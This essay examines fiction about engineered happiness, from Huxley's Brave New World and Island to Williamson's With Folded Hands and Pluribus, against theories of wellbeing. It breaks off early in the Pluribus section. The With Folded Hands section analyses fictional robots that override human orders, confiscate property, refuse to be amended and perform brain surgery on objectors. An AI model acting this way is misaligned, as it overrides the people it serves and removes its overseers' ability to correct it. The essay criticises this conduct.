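# Fiction about engineered happiness and the removal of desire, and what it shows about optimising wellbeing

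## Three theories of wellbeing and two ways to remove dissatisfaction

Engineered happiness is a recurring subject of science fiction and moral philosophy. In the stories, a drug, an operation, a breeding programme or a machine ends people's dissatisfaction by changing the people, while their circumstances stay the same or get worse. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) a government breeds, trains and drugs its citizens into contentment. In later fiction, addicts feed electric current into their own brains, and a man uses a neural implant to set his own likes and dislikes. Philosophers have used similar devices in thought experiments about wellbeing, by which they mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it.

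Dissatisfaction is, at its simplest, a gap between what someone wants and what they have. A tenant who wants a quiet flat and has a noisy one can close the gap by changing her situation, either by moving out or by complaining until the neighbours turn the music down. She can also close it by changing what she wants, either by getting used to the noise or by taking something that stops it bothering her. Someone who records only whether the gap has closed can't tell these outcomes apart.

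People often remove dissatisfaction by changing what they want instead of their circumstances, and this is often sensible. A runner with a bad knee, for example, may take up swimming and stop caring about marathons. Many psychologists took passivity, withdrawal and submissiveness as signs that a person had given up on control. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (1982), Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder disputed that view and proposed a two-process model in which changing oneself, like changing the world, can support a person's sense of control. So the fact that someone has changed herself and left the world alone does not by itself show that she has lost anything.

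Three terms help describe the fictional cases, which are more extreme. Hedonic engineering means deliberately changing a mind, by drug, surgery, genes, electrodes or training, so that it feels better or wants less. Agency is the ability to form one's own aims, act on them, and object to or change one's situation. Satisfaction without agency is contentment in someone who lacks the will or the power to change things. Hedonic engineering does not always produce satisfaction without agency. An antidepressant is a form of hedonic engineering, but it may well give a patient more agency, since she can now get out of bed and look for a better job.

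Whether an intervention reduces agency depends partly on whether it changes feelings or desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a popular account of desire from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On this account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If that is right, removing a desire also removes the disposition to act on it, because the desire is that disposition. A drug that only lifts the mood could in principle leave every aim in place. On a rival account, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so losing desires is less closely tied to losing agency.

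### What the theories imply about a person on a contentment drug

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire-satisfaction theory and objective-list theory, following Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). One case can test all three. A man has wanted for years to run his own restaurant, but he works nights in a warehouse and is miserable until a drug makes him content there for the rest of his life. The drug could either lift his mood while he still wants the restaurant or remove the desire for it.

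Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering. A dinner with friends improves your life to the extent that you enjoy it. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, and by that measure either version of the drug greatly benefits the warehouse worker. The source of the pleasure doesn't matter. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it.

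Critics of hedonism reply with cases of lives that contain plenty of pleasure but still seem poor. In one, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a soul waiting to be born may choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has only faint pleasures but lasts as long as the soul likes. If only intensity and duration matter, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, but many people say they would refuse it at any length. The best-known objection of this kind is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. John Stuart Mill tried to save hedonism by adding quality to Bentham's two measures, so that reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure. A Millian could then rate the drugged man's contentment as low-grade. But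 if the nobility of a pleasure adds value beyond its pleasantness, something other than pleasure contributes to wellbeing, and the theory is arguably no longer hedonism.

Parfit doubted that pleasures share any distinctive feeling. Satisfying an intense thirst feels little like reading a tragedy. He proposed that pleasures have in common that the person wants the experience while having it, and that the experience is better the more she wants it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher James Griffin, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this preference-based hedonism, the torment was the better state for Freud because he preferred it.

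That gives less protection against the contentment drug than it seems to. Parfit points out that we cannot consult only the preferences someone has in the life he actually chose. A person who stays home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party may be glad he did, but he might also have been glad to be at the party had he gone. Parfit therefore compares how strong the person's preferences would be in each alternative. By that rule, the warehouse worker is better off on the drug if it would make him very glad to be on it and he would be only mildly glad to have stayed off it.

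Desire-satisfaction theory holds that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Suppose your friends deceive you, which you want them not to do, and you never find out. A hedonist sees no harm if your experience is unaffected. On the desire theory, your life has gone worse because you didn't get what you wanted. The theory therefore distinguishes the two versions of the drug. If the man still wants his restaurant, his good mood doesn't satisfy that desire, and in that respect he is as badly off as before. If the drug has removed the desire, it no longer counts against his life. Whether he is then better off, or merely different, depends on how one counts satisfied and unmet desires.

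The case for the theory starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with something she finds attractive. Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a 2016 handbook chapter, that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. Economists had a more practical motive, because pleasure is hard to measure while choices reveal preferences. But the central idea awkwardly implies that once the drug has worked, giving the man his restaurant would not benefit him either, as he no longer cares about it.

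Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have with full information. This requirement helps with people who are content because they know too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay because he has no conception of the work outside. People whose desires have shrunk to fit what they can get, which philosophers call adaptive preference, raise a related difficulty. Requiring full information helps much less with the drug, because the warehouse worker may know everything about running a restaurant and still have no interest in it.

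According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they are wanted or enjoyed. A child who learns to read is better off even if she hated the lessons. Parfit's sample list includes rational activity and the development of one's abilities as good things, and manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity as bad things. By that list, the drugged man has given up at least one good, since his abilities as a cook go undeveloped. If somebody else drugged him to keep him at his post, he has also been manipulated. He might still be better off overall if pleasure is also on the list and has enough weight. Some philosophers also list autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, which comes close to counting agency as a part of wellbeing.

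The usual objection is that such lists are elitist, because they let a philosopher tell a contented man that he is missing out. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit people only if those people also want or enjoy them. On this view, a miserable restaurateur gains little from his success, and so does a cheerful man from cheer that is not about anything worthwhile.

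As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so none of these theories determines what anyone may do to the man. A hedonist can believe that the drug would make the man better off and still think it wrong to slip it into his coffee.

### Ten desires and four interventions

How a desire theorist should count, the question left open above, matters a great deal. Suppose a person has ten equally strong desires, six of which are met. Her score could be the number met (6), the share met (60%), or minus the number unmet (−4). We can now apply four interventions, each starting from these ten desires.

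| Intervention | Desires she then has | Number met | Share met | Minus the number unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 60% | −4 |
| Meet one more desire | 10 | 7 | 70% | −3 |
| Delete the four unmet desires | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0 |
| Delete all ten | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Implant 90 easily met desires | 100 | 96 | 96% | −4 |

Implanting desires comes first by a huge margin if wellbeing is measured by the number of desires met. Deleting the four unmet desires comes first if it is measured by the share of desires met. If it is measured by how few desires are unmet, deleting the four ties with deleting all ten, so a person who wants nothing does as well as one who has everything she wants. Meeting one more desire is the only one of the four interventions that changes the world to suit her, and it doesn't come first under any of these rules.

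The share is also easy to inflate. With *n* implanted desires, all met, it equals (6 + *n*) / (10 + *n*). Ninety implants raise it to 96% and 990 raise it to 99.6%, but the four original desires that were unmet remain unmet.

Philosophers have defended something close to two of these rules. Parfit describes a summative theory, which adds up the met desires and subtracts the unmet ones, weighting each by its intensity. With equal weights, the net score starts at 2. It rises to 4 if she gets one more thing she wants, to 6 if someone deletes the four unmet desires, and to 92 with the implants. It falls to 0 if all ten desires are deleted. The implants can still score higher than deleting the four unmet desires even if the implanted desires are weak. If each has strength *w*, where an ordinary desire has strength 1, the implants score 2 + 90*w*, which exceeds 6 once *w* is above 4/90, or about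 one twenty-second of an ordinary desire.

Counting only failures matches the view that Fehige (1998) defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* and calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good. This gives the right answer about the implants, or at least an answer most people will like better, because creating wants in order to satisfy them achieves nothing. But it also means that the row where all ten desires are removed scores as well as a life in which all ten are met. Someone who believes the life with met desires is better needs a reason outside the score.

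The columns also don't record whether the person agreed. A desire theorist could count her refusal as one of her desires, but it would then be weighed, and could be deleted, like any other. If one of the six met desires is that nobody tamper with what she wants, deleting the four unmet desires frustrates it. She ends with five of six desires met, which scores 83% by share and −1 by count of failures. Both scores are still better than the 70% and −3 she would get if the engineer instead met one more desire with her consent. An engineer who wants a perfect score can delete the objection too, leaving five desires, all met.

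Parfit describes a case much like the implants. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, but going without it for more than an hour would be painful. You will have ample supplies for life. By the summative count, the injection benefits you, because a strong desire is met every day and these desires together outweigh your regret at being an addict. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible, and he seems right.

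Parfit shows that a desire theory can't be repaired by ignoring desires a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain wants intensely to be out of it and would prefer not to have that desire, so the repaired theory would imply that the pain is not bad for her. Parfit instead counts global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it, such as the preference not to be an addict or, once addicted, to be cured. Heathwood objects that some people live in the moment and never form a view of their whole lives, and that animals cannot, yet their lives can surely go well or badly. He suggests counting only desires whose objects hold real appeal for the person, rather than bare dispositions to pursue them. This may exclude the desire for the morning injections, but it would still count ninety implanted desires for things the person came to relish.

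Global desires bring the person's own verdict back into the theory, but only because Parfit stipulates that the addict will always regret the addiction. A more thorough engineer would remove the regret too. The person would then have objected to the treatment beforehand but endorse her whole life afterwards. If the theorist weighs the two verdicts by strength, the engineer can make the later one stronger.

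Writers of fiction can stipulate that the treatment works and the contentment lasts, which no clinic could promise. This sets aside the ordinary medical worries and leaves the harder question of what, if anything, a person loses when a treatment removes her dissatisfaction by changing her instead of her circumstances. A simple hedonist has to answer that she loses nothing as long as she feels at least as good as before. Anyone who disagrees has to say what the loss is, and cannot cite her complaints as evidence, because after a successful treatment she has none.

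## Brave New World: contentment bred and drugged into a population

Most citizens of the World State, the global government in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), have never had any complaints, unlike someone who had them before taking a contentment drug. The state grows its citizens in bottles for particular jobs and trains them to like those jobs before they can talk. The novel opens with a tour of the Central London Hatchery, where most of this growing and training happens. It is set in the year 632 After Ford, named for the car manufacturer whom the citizens worship as a god.

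### How the state fits people to their jobs

Officials called Predestinators first forecast how many workers of each type the economy will need, then order the embryos accordingly. There are five castes, from the clever Alphas down through the Betas, Gammas and Deltas to the Epsilons, who do the dullest work. An Alpha or Beta egg becomes one person, but technicians interrupt the growth of the lower-caste eggs with X-rays, cold and alcohol, which makes each one bud into as many as ninety-six identical embryos, enough to staff a small factory.

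The bottles then travel through a cellar for 267 days, while technicians adjust the embryos to their future work. The technicians give lower castes less oxygen, because a shortage damages the brain first. They expose embryos bound for the tropics to hard X-rays whenever the bottles pass through a cool tunnel, so that the children come out with a horror of cold. They half starve future rocket engineers of blood while the embryos are upright and double the supply while they are upside down, so that as adults they are only truly happy standing on their heads. The Director of the Hatchery tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

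After birth, which the citizens call decanting, the training moves to the mind. Nurses put eight-month-old Delta babies on the floor near bowls of roses and bright picture books, and the babies crawl towards them, squealing with pleasure. Once they are playing with the petals and pages, the head nurse sets off a siren and then electrifies the floor. After two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state wants to keep Deltas away from books because reading might undo their conditioning, but it makes them hate flowers for economic reasons. Planners once taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would pay to travel there. They travelled but bought nothing else, since primroses are free. The planners now teach them to hate the countryside but love country sports, which require expensive equipment as well as transport. Nothing the Director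 tells his students suggests that Deltas were less happy under the old policy.

Finer distinctions have to be taught in words, which the state plays to children while they sleep. Early attempts to teach facts this way failed. One boy could recite a sentence about the Nile but couldn't say which river was the longest in Africa. Slogans work much better. Beta children hear a recording in their sleep about how glad they are to be Betas, because Alphas have to work so hard and Gammas are stupid. By the Director's figures, they hear it 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months, or about 47,000 times.

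Soma, the state's drug, deals with whatever discontent remains. A few half-gramme tablets calm anger and make people patient. Deltas collect a ration after work, and when a crowd of them starts jostling in the queue, the official in charge restores order by threatening to stop handing it out. Citizens also get a compulsory monthly treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenaline to give them the physical benefits of fear and rage without a cause for either.

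Conditioning does more than soma to keep citizens content in the novel, though people who cite it tend to talk about the drug. The state has fitted a citizen's desires to her job before she is old enough to take a tablet. We can ask what the warehouse worker who wanted a restaurant would have said about his drug before he took it, but an Epsilon has no earlier self whose view we could consider. The state doesn't have to delete an Epsilon's unmet desires because it has kept them from forming. This is adaptive preference that somebody else has planned in advance. The eight-month-old Delta babies are an exception, since they plainly want the roses for a few moments and protest loudly at the shocks.

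A technician damages an Epsilon embryo's brain by turning down the pump that supplies its oxygen. The embryo would otherwise have had a better brain, so it is hard to defend the system by saying that nobody ends up worse off than before because the Epsilon never had anything better. On an objective-list theory the damage is a great loss, though a hedonist need not agree if the Epsilon ends up just as happy.

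### The argument between Mond and John

In chapters 16 and 17, John, who grew up outside the system, argues with Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe. John, whom Londoners call the Savage, comes from a Reservation where people still have gods, parents and old age, and he knows Shakespeare by heart. After his mother dies heavily drugged with soma, he throws a batch of the Deltas' soma out of a window. The police bring him before Mond with two discontented Alphas, Bernard Marx and Helmholtz Watson.

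Mond thinks contentment is worth the loss of other good things. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the films with added touch that have replaced it. The state has given up tragedy, which Mond thinks nobody can write or understand in a stable society. It has also given up real science, since any discovery might upset the social order, and has kept something more like a cookery book whose recipes nobody may question. In the next chapter he adds religion to the list, along with nobility and heroism, which he calls symptoms of political inefficiency.

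His reasons are partly historical. During the Nine Years' War, people facing anthrax bombs found truth and beauty little help, and they became willing to let the state control even their appetites. He also says the arrangement suits the people it seems to wrong. Eight-ninths of the population belong "below the water line", and he says they are happier than those above it. They work seven and a half hours a day at tasks they find easy, and then they have soma, games, sex and the feelies. An Epsilon likes his work, so doing it is no sacrifice for him.

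Mond supports this with two experiments. The Controllers once settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves. The Alphas schemed against each other to escape the dull jobs and keep the good ones, and within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland, the Controllers cut the working day to four hours, and the only results were unrest and a large rise in soma consumption.

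Neither experiment proves as much as Mond thinks. The state had conditioned the Cyprus settlers for Alpha work, so their failure mainly shows that people trained for one role hate doing another. The Irish workers had presumably grown up with few interests to fill their free time. Mond also says that the Inventions Office has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes, and that the state could synthesise all its food but keeps a third of the population on the land so that the labourers have enough to do. The state therefore breeds Epsilons to meet a need for dull work that it preserves because they would be miserable without the work.

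In chapter 17, John first replies that the state's pleasures degrade the people who enjoy them. Mond asks what they have been degraded from, since by the state's standard a happy, hard-working consumer is perfect. John quotes *Troilus and Cressida* to argue that a thing's worth doesn't depend only on somebody valuing it, and an objective-list theorist would agree. Mond says that this is going rather far, and they get no further because each is right by his own standard.

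John's argument is stronger when it concerns how people respond to hardship. He tells a story from the Reservation about a girl whose suitors had to spend a morning hoeing her garden while magic mosquitoes bit them. Only one young man could stand it, and he won her. Mond points out that civilised men can have girls without any hoeing. John objects that people once either endured their troubles or fought them, while the World State's citizens do neither, because the state has abolished the troubles. This is a weak objection to getting rid of mosquitoes, but people who have never learned to endure or oppose anything are in a poor position if their rulers start to treat them badly. The Deltas queuing for soma, for example, went quiet as soon as an official threatened their ration.

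John then says that he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and lists what comes with it, including cancer, hunger, typhoid and torture. John claims them all. The exchange conflates having a right to something with wanting it. A patient can insist on her right to refuse an operation and still hope to get well. John could have claimed the right to refuse soma without accepting typhoid. He accepts it because he believes that suffering is good for people. At the end, he whips himself and then hangs himself.

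Mond shrugs and grants John the right to be unhappy. The state loses almost nothing by this, because John is one man and no Delta will ever ask for the same right.

### Exiles and Controllers

Bernard and Helmholtz show that the conditioning sometimes fails. Helmholtz, who writes for the state, is unhappy writing when he has nothing to say. Bernard turns down soma because he would rather be himself and miserable than somebody else and jolly. Mond sends both men to islands. Bernard begs and sobs until three footmen carry him off for soma vapour. Helmholtz asks for a bad climate because he thinks storms would help his writing, and he settles on the Falklands. Mond says that exile is a reward, because the islands hold the most interesting people in the world. He adds that it is lucky there are so many islands, because otherwise the state would presumably have to put such people in the lethal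 chamber.

Mond once faced a similar choice. As a young physicist he did unauthorised research, and his superiors offered him either an island, where he could continue it, or a place on the Controllers' Council. He chose to serve other people's happiness, and he says he sometimes regrets giving up science. Having known both lives, he comes closer than anyone else in the novel to what Mill called a competent judge, and he never says that contentment was the better life for him.

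The World State needs such people. Somebody has to set the number of Epsilons, decide which inventions to suppress, and notice when a policy like the one about flowers has failed. An Epsilon couldn't do this, and probably neither could anyone who simply believed the slogans. Mond keeps banned books in a safe and breaks the laws he makes. The Alphas below him need some freedom of choice to do their jobs, and a few of them make choices the state doesn't want, which is why it needs the islands.

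If we only add up pleasure, the contentment of the population outweighs the regret of a handful of Controllers and the loneliness of some exiles. But the population depends entirely on the judgment of a few people it cannot remove or even criticise. If Mond's successor were stupid or cruel, nobody below him could do much about it.

### David Pearce's case for better engineering

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He is a negative utilitarian, which means that he ranks preventing suffering above creating pleasure, though he thinks that people with other moral views should support the project too. His essay *Brave New World?* (2000) is a long reply to Huxley, and part of it concerns how badly the World State does its own job. In *Things Go Wrong*, one of its sections, Pearce points out that the citizens are not all happy.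 Bernard is insecure, the islands are full of misfits, and Lenina Crowne, who works at the Hatchery, feels ill when her soma runs out on a visit to the Reservation. (Pearce adds that Lenina has lupus, but he seems to have misread the book. Huxley writes that the red light in the embryo cellar makes everyone there look as if they have it.)

Pearce considers soma a poor drug because it gives only shallow, fake happiness. In the essay's *False Happiness* section, he argues that better drugs could deepen emotion and sharpen awareness, and that we can learn little about them from one fictional drug. He also rejects the idea that people can know real joy only if they have known despair. People in chronic pain don't need happy interludes to know that they are suffering, so joy may not need a contrast either. Evolution shaped our ordinary moods to spread genes, and Pearce sees no reason to think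 them more authentic than carefully designed ones. He expects designed happiness to feel more real than ordinary life does now. That wouldn't satisfy Bernard, who said over the Channel that he wanted to be himself, because a pill could make him feel like himself whether or not he was.

Pearce sets out his own proposal in a 2007 essay, collected in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). He wants people to live on gradients of wellbeing, so that everything feels good but some things feel better than others. He doesn't recommend uniform bliss, because people in that state would stop responding to their surroundings and wouldn't want to raise children. Suppose a woman's mood normally ranges from −5 to +5, and an engineer raises the whole range by 10, to between +5 and +15. A burnt hand might then feel like +5 and a good conversation like +14, so she would still have a reason to take her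 hand off the stove.

As evidence, Pearce cites the small minority of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are extremely happy nearly all the time, though their happiness varies, and he describes them as energetic, productive and creative. He says that happier people tend to explore more and respond to a wider range of rewards than depressed people, so they are less likely to get stuck in a rut. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that contentment must make people passive. But hyperthymic people live among others who still get miserable and angry, and nobody has seen a whole society of them.

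Adding 10 to every mood also works only if people act on the differences between moods. Some actions may require mood to fall below a fixed level. A woman might leave a bad marriage only when she can't bear it any longer, and the added 10 could keep her from ever reaching that point. Charles McCormick makes a political version of this objection in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce. He argues that unhappy people often lead social change because they feel the injustice of the present order, and that Pearce has to show why the engineered happy would want to change anything instead of retreating into private pleasures. This worry is more serious during the transition than after Pearce's project is complete, when nobody would be left suffering. McCormick expects the rich to get these technologies first, and a happy minority could then easily ignore a miserable majority.

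Pearce's more radical reply to Huxley is that if nobody could have an unpleasant experience, it would make little sense to say that things had gone wrong, so a happy dystopia is close to a contradiction. He thinks we find the idea nightmarish only because we judge it with "darkened minds". A hedonist may well accept this argument, but an objective-list theorist won't. McCormick fairly asks how Pearce transcended his own darkened mind. If low mood distorts our judgments about engineered happiness, it could distort the favourable ones too.

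Pearce is mostly discussing a different society from the one John objects to. John objects to a society whose people cannot strive, create anything serious or refuse. Pearce's people could do all of these things, and a suitor could keep hoeing because winning the girl would feel better than resting. Pearce disputes only that happiness caused the World State's defects. He has a point, since the oxygen shortage, the shocks and the slogans are what fit Huxley's citizens to particular jobs, and raising someone's mood needn't do that.

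The right to be unhappy is harder for Pearce to answer. In his introduction to the 2017 collection, he writes that unpleasant experience will soon be optional, but in *Things Go Wrong* he imagines a civilisation in which it is genetically impossible. John could have his right in the first case, but in the second somebody would have made the decision before he was born, as the Predestinators do. Pearce answers that all parents already run a genetic experiment on children who never agreed to it, and some of those children inherit a tendency to depression. This shows that leaving things to nature isn't neutral. Still, a child with a high mood and undamaged abilities could grow up to question her parents' choice, and it would matter a great deal whether she could reverse it.

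### *Island*, and what a novel can prove

Huxley later thought he had given John too narrow a choice. In a 1946 foreword, he wrote that if he rewrote the book, he would offer John a third option besides the World State and the Reservation. It would be a community of exiles with a decentralised economy and co-operative politics, which would use science and technology as though they "had been made for man".

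Huxley's last novel, *Island* (1962), also describes a contented society with a drug. The people of Pala, a Pacific island, have lived well for 120 years under institutions that a Buddhist king and a Scottish doctor founded. Most of them take the drug, moksha-medicine, only a few times a year, and they compare it to a banquet, with meditation as the daily dinner. They use it to understand their situation better and to prepare for death, whereas citizens of the World State use soma to avoid thinking about theirs. Adolescents first take moksha-medicine at a ceremony where Dr Robert MacPhail, the doctor's grandson, asks them what they will do with the experience once it has passed.

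Murugan, the island's crown prince, refuses the drug and says the visions aren't of anything real. Dr Robert answers that music doesn't refer to anything outside itself either, and that the experience can still transform a person's life. This is a good defence of the experience, but it gives less support to his further claim that the drug shows people what they really are, because a transforming experience can also be misleading.

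The Palanese also condition their children and assign jobs by physique and temperament. Both societies shape people, so the difference lies more in what people can do afterwards. A Palanese adult can examine how she lives and decide whether to take the drug again, and Dr Robert argues with Murugan instead of dosing him. This tolerance harms Pala, because Murugan eventually hands the island over to a neighbouring ruler who wants its oil.

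Huxley's two novels are useful as thought experiments but aren't evidence about real drugs, because he decided what each fictional drug would do. A reader who condemns soma but approves of moksha-medicine can't be objecting simply to happiness from a drug, and has to work out what else bothers her. It might be the drug's purpose, who controls the supply, or what the state did to people before they took it. The comparison is rough because the two societies also differ in their families, economies and religions.

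Another reason to be careful with novels on this subject comes from *Serious Stories* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality. He argues that stories need conflict, so contented worlds read badly. Mond says much the same to John: happiness is never grand, and contentment has none of the glamour of a fight against misfortune. Pearce applies the point to art in *Philistine*, another part of his essay. He predicts that work by and for very happy people would seem vapid to us because our own moods have shaped our taste. Huxley's choice of characters adds to the effect, since we see London largely through Bernard, Helmholtz and John, who don't fit in, and never spend a chapter in the head of a contented Delta. Even in *Island*, Huxley brings in a shipwrecked agent of an oil magnate and ends with a betrayal.

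This bias could explain why the World State seems dull and its pleasures squalid. It is less able to explain objections that remain without the story. For example, a technician reduces an embryo's oxygen so that the adult will be content to work in a sewer. That description has no plot or sympathetic misfit, but people can still disagree about whether the technician has wronged anyone. *Island* also provides a partial check. Most people on Pala are contented too, so a reader who merely found contentment unattractive on the page should dislike Pala about as much as London. If she would happily live on Pala, she probably objects to something else about London.

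## With Folded Hands and Pluribus: caretakers that must make people happy

The World State's human Controllers could in principle stop conditioning people. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), nobody can stop the caretakers, including the man who built them. These robots, the humanoids, follow a rule that their inventor meant kindly, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and by the end they are operating on the brains of people who object. The caretaker in Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025) is gentler. A virus has joined nearly all of humanity into one contented mind, which remembers everybody's earlier life and says the new one is better. Both stories raise the question of whether people's approval of a change is evidence in its favour when the change produced that approval.

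### From a free trial to brain surgery

Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, walks home one afternoon past a showroom that wasn't there a week before. Its staff are small, black, graceful humanoids, all controlled by one brain on a distant planet called Wing IV. One of them offers him a free home trial and says that humanoids have been "successful in eliminating human unhappiness" on many other planets.

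The next morning, a humanoid is waiting in his office with a document that would assign all his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. It calls this "merely a legal formality". Underhill says he would rather run his own business and support his own family. The humanoid tells him this is impossible and that people no longer need to care for themselves.

The humanoids persuade people mostly through free trials, and they never hit anyone or even raise their voices. One of Underhill's salesmen gets a humanoid, learns from it that he doesn't have to work any more, and quits. A customer wants to return the android she bought last week because she has seen something better. The bank, which has just received a large deposit from the Institute, refuses to lend Underhill any more money. He still won't sign, so the humanoids that have taken over the bank bankrupt him through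 the courts, and one of them drives a bulldozer into his shop.

Underhill is so upset after seeing his banker that he drives through cross traffic. A humanoid helping the police pulls him over and tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings". It says that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that nobody will need a police force once every person is "completely supervised".

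Sam Moskowitz reprinted the story in *Doorway Into Time*. Its second half takes place mostly in and around Underhill's home. His wife, Aurora, is thrilled with her trial humanoid, which cooks, does her hair and gives their daughter a music lesson. Then the humanoids start removing whatever might hurt someone. They take Aurora's needles, keep her away from hot stoves and sharp knives, and confiscate her novels because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Their son loses his football and skates. Underhill can't work the bathroom taps, since somebody might try to drown himself. When the humanoids take Aurora's sweets because being even slightly overweight shortens life, she says in tears that she hates them all and asks whether the family can ever get rid of them. A nearby humanoid assures her that they will serve everyone forever.

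The daughter, Gay, wanted to be a great musician. Nobody takes her violin away, but she gives it up because she could never play as well as her new teachers, however hard she practised. A law against confiscating people's things would have saved the football, but it would not have stopped Gay from giving up the violin.

Aurora's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He had discovered a new physical force, and the weapons that others made from it killed nearly everything on Wing IV. Horrified, he built machines that nobody could use for war. He also protected their central brain against all human tampering, because politicians and soldiers were already trying to get hold of his work. He assumed that most people were grateful until a stranger broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man away to operate on him. When Sledge next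 saw him, the man had a silly grin, didn't remember the attack, and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. Sledge then toured the planet and found people sitting idle, with science forbidden and most sports ruled too dangerous. He tried to rewrite the directive, and the humanoids put him on a ship and told him never to come back.

In Underhill's garage apartment, the two men build a weapon to destroy the central brain from 109 light years away. It fails. The humanoids knew about it all along and let Sledge finish because they want it as a source of power. Sledge collapses, fighting for breath. Years ago he gave himself an exemption that bars humanoids from helping or hindering him unless he asks, so the nearest one stands there. He gives up the exemption, and they carry him off for treatment.

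Underhill visits Sledge in hospital the next day and sees bandages on the back of his head. A humanoid says it has removed a benign brain tumour that had made Sledge imagine he invented the humanoids and had given him an "irrational belief that he did not like the Prime Directive". Sledge says he feels much better and that the humanoids are "pretty wonderful", whoever designed them. He doesn't say he is happy, but a humanoid says so in the car afterwards and asks Underhill what is the matter. Underhill, terrified, says he has just found out that he is perfectly happy too, and that nobody will have to operate.

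### Why "obey" loses to "guard"

The motto lists obeying before guarding but doesn't rank them. William Stoddard points out in *Perfect Servants* (2006) that Isaac Asimov's robots work under much the same rules, but theirs are explicitly ranked, so a robot must obey people except where obeying would let a human come to harm. The humanoids behave as if they had the same exception. Stoddard says they are only nominally bound to obey, because their overriding duty to protect people authorises them to take away all meaningful choice.

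An exception for harm can cancel a machine's whole duty to obey. Suppose a machine discards every option except the safest, and consults a person's wishes only about what is left. The person's orders then matter only when two options are equally safe. If Aurora wants her hair piled up instead of hanging down, she gets it. If she wants to drive, and her chance of dying on the trip is one in a million higher than with a humanoid at the wheel, the machine refuses. With forty years left to live, she would lose about 21 minutes of life on average by taking that risk. She might well think an afternoon's drive is worth that, but the machine never makes the comparison. Almost everything people enjoy is slightly more dangerous than sitting still, so the machine would forbid it.

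The rule also makes the humanoids refuse the order that people most want to give, which is to leave. By the humanoids' standard, no order is more harmful, because obeying it would leave people with no protection. Sledge's personal exemption fails for the same reason. After he tries to destroy the central brain, a humanoid tells him that respect for his freedom is "subordinate to the Prime Directive, as you know".

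The directive doesn't mention happiness, and it leads to surgery only because the humanoids treat unhappiness as a kind of harm. Their protection makes people miserable, but relaxing it would bring back accidents. Surgery removes the misery while keeping everybody indoors. In the earlier example of ten desires, the humanoids would be deleting the four unmet ones, most of which they had stopped people from fulfilling.

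The humanoids can also dismiss anyone who points this out. When Underhill says they are choking the life out of mankind, one replies that his attempt to stop them proves he can't tell good from evil. They treat Sledge's dislike of the directive as a symptom of a supposed tumour and operate on him. David Pearce's suggestion that only "darkened minds" find a happy dystopia nightmarish could be misused to dismiss critics in the same way, although Pearce himself tries to persuade them.

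There is a case for the humanoids, because they end war, crime and poverty. Asimov treats a similar arrangement with approval in *The Evitable Conflict*, in which machines plan the world's economy and quietly ruin the executives who oppose them. Stoddard reads both writers as describing the planned state, with Asimov in favour and Williamson against. Sledge had seen a war sterilise a planet, and someone who had lived through that might reasonably choose supervision over another war. But people under the humanoids cannot choose a service that prevents wars and still lets them keep their sweets. Sledge wanted something like this when he tried to amend the directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose.

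Williamson's sequel, the novel *The Humanoids* (1949), gives an altered man's opinion at more length. Its hero, the scientist Clay Forester, fights the humanoids for most of the book. Near the end they alter his mind, and he comes to accept them and believe he was wrong. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of an edition containing both works, calls the novel the more hopeful of the two. Stoddard leaves open whether Williamson sincerely endorses the humanoids or means the ending as grim irony, like that of Orwell's *1984*. Forester's approval can't settle the question, because he would approve under either reading. Frank Ironsmith, a clerk at Forester's observatory, is better evidence in the humanoids' favour, because he makes his peace with them without any treatment.

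### What the joined will and won't do

*Pluribus* ran for nine episodes on Apple TV from November to December 2025. Astronomers pick up a signal from deep space that contains the recipe for a virus. The virus escapes from a laboratory, and the people it infects deliberately spread it to everyone else. This event, the Joining, merges the infected into a single mind called the Others. Only thirteen people are immune. One is Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered novelist in Albuquerque whose partner, Helen, dies during the Joining.

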